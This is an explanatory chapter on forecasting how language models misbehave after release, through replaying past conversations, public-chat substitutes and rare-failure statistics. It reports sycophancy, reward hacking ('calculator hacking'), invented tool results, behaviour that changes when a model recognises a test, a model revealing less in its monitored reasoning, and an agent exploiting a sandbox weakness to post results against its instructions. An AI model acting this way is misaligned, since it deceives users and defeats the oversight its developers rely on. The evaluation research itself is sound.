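OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

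OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. The company's test sets gave good results, but they "weren't broad or deep enough" to catch the behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

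The A/B test used real conversations, so unrealistic inputs can't explain why it missed the problem. It measured what users approved of, and users sometimes approve of flattery. The update's training had also rewarded responses that got a thumbs-up from users, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy. An evaluator therefore needs both realistic inputs and a way to find bad behaviour that users don't complain about.

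In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation. Before releasing a new model, the company uses it to replay a random sample of past conversations and searches the new replies for misbehaviour. In this section, coverage means how closely the tested inputs match the mix of production traffic.

### From past conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

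1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions of a model judge for each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast of how often users will see that behaviour.
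5. After the release, the same judges with the same instructions grade a sample of real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked an older model for a savings plan, received one, and then asked what 4% of £12,500 is. In the simulation, the new model is given the request, the old plan and the second question, and answers only the second question. The user doesn't react to the new answer, so the method can't show how a conversation would develop from there. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

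Nobody has to think of the savings plan in advance, whereas the writer of a Petri seed would. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage therefore depends only on the sample size and the sensitivity of the audit. Unlike Petri's seeds, a random sample of conversations also contains temptations to deceive about as often as users create them, so the measured rates are meaningful outside the test.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they reply. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to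 have finished a task. GPT-5 did all the grading.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", which are production conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The second assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

Nine categories had challenging prompts, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the right direction for 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts gave it for seven. The two methods differed in only five cases, three on extremism and two on help with violence, and the simulation was right in all five. On extremism, no model gave an unsafe answer to any challenging prompt, so those prompts could not show a change. They came from earlier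 models' failures and apparently contained none of the situations in which the newer models fail.

Five disagreements in two categories are limited evidence for a general claim. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got the direction right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, which is close to guessing. Getting the direction wrong matters less when the rate hardly changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change substantially.

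The simulation also gives estimates of the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between the forecast and real rates across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

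These figures look less impressive next to a forecast that assumes rates won't change. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets this order roughly right will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

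| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

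The method did best in the first row, where the rate of false statements about tools tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. In the fifth row, the method forecast a large fall, but the rate rose. The forecast missed a two-and-a-half-fold rise in emotional reliance, one of the categories closest to the GPT-4o problem.

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases the judges later found. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, which did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). This score gives most weight to common behaviours. By far the largest differences were a gain on false statements about tools and a loss on made-up facts, which almost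 cancelled out.

The simulation did better where rates changed. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But before the release, a developer could not have known which categories these would be, only where the forecast differed from the old rate by that much. For GPT-5.4, it did so in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them.

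Two details of the registration affect how far the results can be trusted. The researchers filed their first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, but before seeing the outcomes, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the other weakened the registered result against the challenging prompts from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say that this result should no longer count as confirmation.

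### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was on a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched for information. If asked for 4% of £12,500, it might enter the sum in the browser and present the result as something it had looked up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training in a way the developers didn't intend.

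Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. They ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour in time. The old conversations did not need to contain calculator hacking, because the new model produced it when answering ordinary requests.

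This is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew what there was to find when they checked. For GPT-5.4, an audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, provided that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The calculator hacking case is the main evidence for that assumption.

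The method was much worse at forecasting how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold difference. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the simulated conditions differ from the real product. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate these by comparing three rates:

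- A, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers old conversations from GPT-5.2, which is the forecast.
- B, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers a second time in its own conversations, in the simulated conditions.
- C, the rate in GPT-5.4's real replies.

A and B come from the same model in the same simulated conditions, so they differ only in the conversations. B and C come from the same conversations, so they differ only in the conditions. The total error is the product of the two:

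C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

If A is 10, B is 12 and C is 36, the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the conditions for a factor of 3. If A is 10, B is 20 and C is 10, each source causes an error of a factor of 2, but the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With perfect conditions, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a difference, since corrected, between the software they used to run the model and the software that runs ChatGPT. The conversations were a fairly good sample, but the input also includes the tools and software around the model, as it does for the agent scaffolds that Hardy and colleagues compared.

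Changes in the conversations over time also matter. Rates typically varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. The researchers sampled from the whole period in which each older model was in use, but now think the most recent weeks would have been a better guide.

### Conversations that depend on tools

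Conditions are hardest to reproduce when a model works as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tool results, as Petri's auditor does, but gave it much more to work from. It had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of real tool results and read-only connections to some services.

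The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model received a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds of testing against this kind of judge, so a different judge might still notice differences.

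OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI treats this result as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers have different tasks.

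The judge in that comparison read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the same document, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Part of the 53% could therefore come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. Astra also misbehaved less in several tests that score its actions, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

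### Public conversations as a substitute

People outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether public chats can be used instead. The chats came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations. GPT-5 graded the replies in 19 categories, and Sheahan and Carroll compared each category's rate with its rate in production.

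On average, the WildChat rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones, and in 95% of cases they were within a factor of 11. That margin is wide for a single forecast, but narrow enough to distinguish behaviours that occur once in 100,000 replies from those that occur once in a thousand. WildChat messages also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, although people had written them more than a year before the model existed.

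Comparisons between models were weaker. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories as closest to the work of agents, including false claims about tools, promises to work in the background and calculator hacking. Errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the other 13. This figure and the threefold average must have been calculated with different kinds of average, since an ordinary mean over all 19 categories would then be at least 12. A few very large errors probably account for the 37. The results were poor because hardly any of the sampled conversations resemble a long task with tools.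 About two-thirds have at most two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for the dishonest and evasive behaviours rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error about tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is easier to detect when the chain of thought shows the doubt.

### Agreement with Petri

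Anyone can use WildChat, so it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also appear in a published chart of Petri scores. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

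This is surprising because the tests have almost nothing in common. Petri's long, invented conversations are meant to bring out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists of short, ordinary requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them.

One possibility is that replies to ordinary requests reflect a general quality that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, a developer could learn a good deal about rare and serious failures from common conversations. This would fit Petrova and Burden's finding that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others.

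The other explanation is that Petri's overall score also mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as invented facts, poorly judged refusals and a readiness to go along with anything the user asks. In that case, the agreement would provide little evidence about serious misbehaviour. Petri's average would cover serious misbehaviour less well than the content of the seeds suggests, because common faults would affect the average much more than rare ones.

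The overall correlation doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It could also arise because newer models tended to score better on both tests, which would make the two rankings similar even if the tests measure different things. A more informative check would compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for, say, deception or self-preservation, among models released at about the same time.

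The judge may also distort the results, because it came from OpenAI and could favour models trained on the same company's policies. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates.

### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. People usually describe it as a problem of honesty, because a model might behave well only while someone is watching. It is also a problem of coverage, because if every item in an evaluation looks like a test, the evaluation leaves out inputs that don't, which are nearly all of what users send.

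Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of inputs that look like tests and 2% of inputs that don't, and that 5% of users' messages look like tests. Users will then see misbehaviour in about 1.9% of replies, while an evaluation whose items all look like tests will show about 0.1%. Adding more items of that kind would not close this gap.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different inputs are. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own past conversations as real use or a test. They also had monitors check its chain of thought for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it. The scheming tests in the table check whether a model secretly works against its developers or users.

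| Source of the inputs | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 100.0% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.0% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100.0% | 0% | 29.1% |

The clues were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Some real users send these too. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

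A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the scheming tests, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 27% of them. That average comes mainly from one large dataset about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the share was 44%, while in eight of the 15 scheming datasets it was zero. Metagaming was much more common, and the monitors judged that it influenced the model's decisions far more in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

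The similarity between real and replayed conversations is good evidence that replay avoids most of these clues. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Before a release, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might detect that their style differs from its own. The chain of thought is also a weaker guide for newer models if they reveal less in it, as Astra does.

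### From tested inputs to other inputs

Tests like these are black-box tests, because they record what a model produces and don't examine the computation inside it. Without further assumptions, black-box results don't support a conclusion about any input outside the tested set. For example, a program that only looks up stored correct answers to a test's questions would get full marks but couldn't answer anything else. Similarly, a model that recognises every item in a safety test and routes it to a harmless component would pass, no matter how dangerous the component that handles all other requests was.

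Nobody thinks that current models work like the table, but people dismiss it because of a belief about how models generalise, which the test scores alone don't establish. People with different beliefs can therefore interpret the same result differently. A clean safety test will reassure someone who expects models to behave consistently, but not someone who expects them to behave strategically.

Random sampling removes the need for some of these assumptions. If the evaluator draws the conversations at random after training has ended, and future users have the same mix of conversations, the failure rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the failure rate in use, regardless of how the model works internally. The table would fail immediately because it has no entries for the new conversations. The test would also expose the model with two components, unless that model could distinguish replayed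 conversations from live ones.

Replay therefore works only if future conversations resemble past ones and the model behaves the same in replayed conversations as in live ones. A developer can check both conditions to some extent after a release, which is the purpose of the fifth step. Hand-written questions require a stronger assumption because they are not a sample of what users ask.

### What past conversations leave out

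Williams and colleagues sampled randomly from only part of OpenAI's traffic. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, all use of the models through other companies' software, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The main forecasts also excluded Codex. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects they find most sensitive, so the rate of misbehaviour could be different in the excluded conversations.

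Past conversations also don't include the new things people will do with a more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use by employees, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's request. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results to GitHub.

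Earlier models had given up at that point. A replay of their conversations might have included the same request, but a single new reply would not have revealed an hour of searching. A simulated environment would have needed the same weakness as the real one. OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. It now says a test should match the length of real tasks as well as their distribution.

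Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about five times a day in a service with 50 million daily conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay risky kinds of conversation more often and then correct the rates for the uneven sampling. This would not help with a failure that no past conversation can set off. A separate method puts statistical bounds on how often events that never appeared in a test could happen.

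AI developers have the best data but also a commercial interest in the result. An outside evaluator can repeat the WildChat experiment but has no production rates to check it against, and nobody has yet tested whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models as well as it predicts that of OpenAI's. Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers compare public datasets with their private traffic and publish how well they match. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site within the company.

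## Estimating failures that the test set did not show

Evaluators have several ways to estimate how often failures occur when they are too rare to appear in a sample of conversations. After a test without failures, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. After a test with failures, they can estimate how often users will see new kinds of failure. They can also extrapolate from inputs that came close to causing a failure. In this section, coverage means the probability that the next input or failure is of a kind the test contained.

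### The rule of three

Let p be the share of replies in use that are failures, and let an evaluator check N replies to inputs drawn independently from the target distribution. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/N, the test would have had a greater than 95% chance of showing at least one failure. The bound isn't an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. The last column of the table shows how many failures a day each bound would mean for a service that gives a million replies a day.

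| Replies without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, Apollo Research's example of a guarantee, would therefore take about 30,000 clean replies. The 3/N bound covers only failures that the judge can recognise. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound on the total failure rate is 6/N.

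The rule also requires independent draws, so 100,000 rewordings of one question do not justify the 0.003% bound. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of questions, however they are worded, and never fails on the rest. An evaluator who picks one question at random and rewords it 100,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The rule would then put the failure rate below 0.003%, although the true rate is 1%. The test contains only one independent question, so N = 1, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. At most, the result shows that the model rarely fails on that question.

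With 1,000 questions in 100 wordings each, the correct upper bound on the failure rate is between 0.003% and 0.3%. An effective sample size would narrow this range, but calculating it requires the correlation between scores, which can't be estimated from a test without failures because all the scores are the same. A cautious evaluator would count the questions rather than the wordings and report 0.3%.

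Sampling many replies to the same input can reveal failures that a single reply would miss, though it is no substitute for testing new inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 requests that a model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. One reply per request is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but it can't establish that any particular request is safe. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

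### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies an evaluator needs to estimate how often a model fails. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a lower weight to correct for this. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a hundredth of a failure. Angell and colleagues made models less safe by altering their internal activity. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to get matching estimates, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

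*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to the inputs by sampling more of those on which a model tends to fail. For models with error rates of about 0.01% to 0.1%, its standard errors were about 1% of the estimated rate. At a rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million answers to reach that precision, because it would need about 10,000 failures. The reweighted estimate is correct on average, but a sampler that seldom reaches some kind of failure will usually miss it and underestimate the rate.

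### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that a sample does not contain. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), he was reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they broke wartime codes. The estimate is simple:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

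If an audit finds 200 failures of 30 kinds, and 8 of those kinds appear only once, the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 8/200, or 4%. This is because, if an auditor had seen all but one of the 200 failures, the remaining one would be of a new kind only if it belonged to one of the 8 kinds that appear once. That is true of 8 of the 200 failures.

The same reasoning works for averages. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the chance that this kind is absent from n − 1 draws and appears in the next. Summing this over all kinds gives the average missing mass after n − 1 draws, so the estimate is very nearly unbiased.

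The 4% is a share of failures, not of replies. If 0.1% of replies are failures, new kinds will appear in about 4 of every 100,000 replies, or 40 a day in a service that gives a million replies daily. The estimate does not directly measure how many new kinds there are or how serious they might be. One unseen kind is very unlikely to make up the whole 4%, because 200 draws would miss a kind that common only 0.03% of the time. Forty kinds that each made up 0.1% of failures would fit the result better, since 200 draws would miss each of them 82% of the time.

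The same method estimates coverage when it is applied to users' requests instead of failures. If 30 of the kinds in a random sample of 1,000 requests appear only once, then about 3% of all requests are of kinds missing from the sample (the missing mass), and the coverage is about 97%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this to a stricter measure, in which a kind counts as covered only if the sample contains a minimum number of examples of it. Neither calculation works for a hand-written test, because it isn't a random sample.

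### How kinds and chance affect the estimate

The estimate, like a measure of breadth, depends on how the auditor divides failures into kinds. One auditor might treat an invented weather report and an invented train timetable as two kinds, while another might count both as invented tool results. If the auditor merged the 8 failures that had no others of their kind into more common kinds, the estimate would fall from 4% to zero, and if every failure counted as its own kind, it would rise to 100%. An evaluator should fix the rules for sorting failures before the audit and publish them with the result. The failures must also be independent, because two similar failures in one conversation would make it look as if the audit had found a rare kind twice.

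Chance matters as well when the estimate rests on 8 kinds. If the kinds occur independently, the number seen once would typically vary by up to about √8, or 2.8, between audits of this size. This alone moves the estimate by about 1.4 percentage points either way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than:

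1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the error bound is 36 percentage points, so the missing mass could be anywhere between zero and 40%. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the bound has to hold even for the least favourable distribution. Reducing the bound to 4 points would take about 16,000 failures.

### Why no estimate works for every distribution

That guarantee limits the error in percentage points, but for rare events the relative error is often more important. If the true value is 2%, an estimate of 4% is only 2 points off but twice as high as it should be. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proved that no method achieves a small relative error for every distribution, however much data it has.

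Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample. Each distribution is divided into levels with total probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From the second level onwards, each level contains two kinds of event, one with a quarter of the level's probability and the other with three-quarters. For example, two such distributions might differ only at the 1/64 level. In one, kind A has a quarter of that level's probability and kind B has three-quarters. In the other, the shares are reversed.

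A sample of 208 events might contain every kind down to A, but not B or anything rarer. The levels rarer than B have a total probability of 1/64. The missing mass is therefore (3/4 + 1)/64, or 2.7%, in the first distribution and (1/4 + 1)/64, or 2.0%, in the second. A method that uses only the sample must give the same estimate in both cases. The true values have a ratio of 7 to 5, so any estimate is wrong by at least a sixth of the true value for one of the distributions.

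Mossel and Ohannessian then show that a larger sample doesn't remove the problem. Each time the sample doubles, the same ambiguity appears one level further down, and its probability never falls below 2 in 10,000. For any method, they go through the levels in order and choose the arrangement of the two shares on which the method fails. Together these choices form a single distribution on which the method fails at larger and larger sample sizes.

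The proof rules out a guarantee that holds in every case, so an evaluator has to assume something about how quickly the kinds become rarer. It does not show that estimates are usually wrong, because the probability of 2 in 10,000 is small. Good–Turing has a small relative error in large samples if the expected number of kinds seen once keeps growing with the sample, as it does when there are very many rare kinds. If each kind is half as likely as the one before, that number stays at about 1.4, and the estimate from 200 failures can be 0%, 0.5% or 1%, for example, depending on the sample. An evaluator can check whether the number is growing by counting the kinds seen once after 50, 100 and 200 failures. In the halving case, an evaluator who knows that each kind is rarer than the last by a constant factor can use a different method, because the sample is then enough to estimate that factor.

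### Elicitation probability

Both calculations so far treat each reply as a failure or a success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, get more information from each input by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% would look safe in most tests but is much more dangerous than one with a probability of 1 in 100 million.

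If the queries in use have elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ... (1 − p_n)

The queries most likely to elicit a failure often account for most of the expected failures. Suppose 9,999 queries each have a 1 in 100 million chance of eliciting a failure and one has a 10% chance. That one query accounts for 99.9% of the expected failures. Larger deployments are more likely to include such a query, so the highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of queries. Small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

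### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 1% has a score of −1.5, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.4. The conversion is useful for extrapolation because any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

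ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three distributions. The line is straight for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The evaluator finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then sets S to 1/n and solves for ψ. This gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which the evaluator uses as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

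In the table's invented example, the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times as rare. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries cover the range between the first two rows, and the last two rows are extrapolations.

| How rare the query is | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.2 | 0.012% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.7 | 0.42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
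| 1 in 100,000 | −0.7 | 13% |

The worst query in the test would cause a failure in fewer than one in 200 replies, but the worst of 100,000 queries would cause one in about one in eight. This forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the score rose by only 0.3 at each step, the worst of 100,000 queries would cause a failure in one in 20 replies.

Mossel and Ohannessian extend their proof to continuous scores and show that no method can estimate, with a small relative error for every distribution, how often new scores will exceed the highest one seen. The forecast therefore depends on the additional assumption that the straight line continues, and ten points are not enough to check it.

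### How good the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. They tested Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts covered up to 900 times as many queries as the tests.

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

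The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Jones and colleagues also varied a model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question. The method did better in this test, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

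Most of the forecasts about dangerous topics concerned the probability of one exact text, although many other texts could be just as harmful. A program can calculate that probability without sampling any replies. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure such probabilities. They also successfully forecast the worst risk on unseen queries, but their queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random between the test and deployment sets. Almost every request had wordings in both sets, so the result applies to new wordings, not new requests.

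### Forecasts on real prompts

Jones and colleagues also split their queries at random, so the test and deployment sets came from the same distribution. Even then, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query that produces the highest scores. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined this using about 85,600 real WildChat prompts labelled toxic in the dataset's moderation data. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word.

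The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast. This summary is pessimistic because it uses each model's worst size, and the tests contained only 44 prompts. With 5,000 test prompts, however, forecasts for four of five scores, including the length and toxicity of text, were too high on average.

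Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is noise in the highest test scores, which tends to make forecasts too high when the line uses only ten scores. The second is curvature, meaning that the scores don't follow a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the deployment set contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the test set lacks, and it makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, such inputs made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting a different curve can reduce the second part but not the third, because the test scores contain no information about the missing kind of input.

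### When use differs from the test

The rule of three, Good–Turing and the line all assume that the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs. That assumption failed in an early handwriting-recognition contest described in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026). The training samples came from US Census workers, but the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the workers' handwriting did much worse on the students'.

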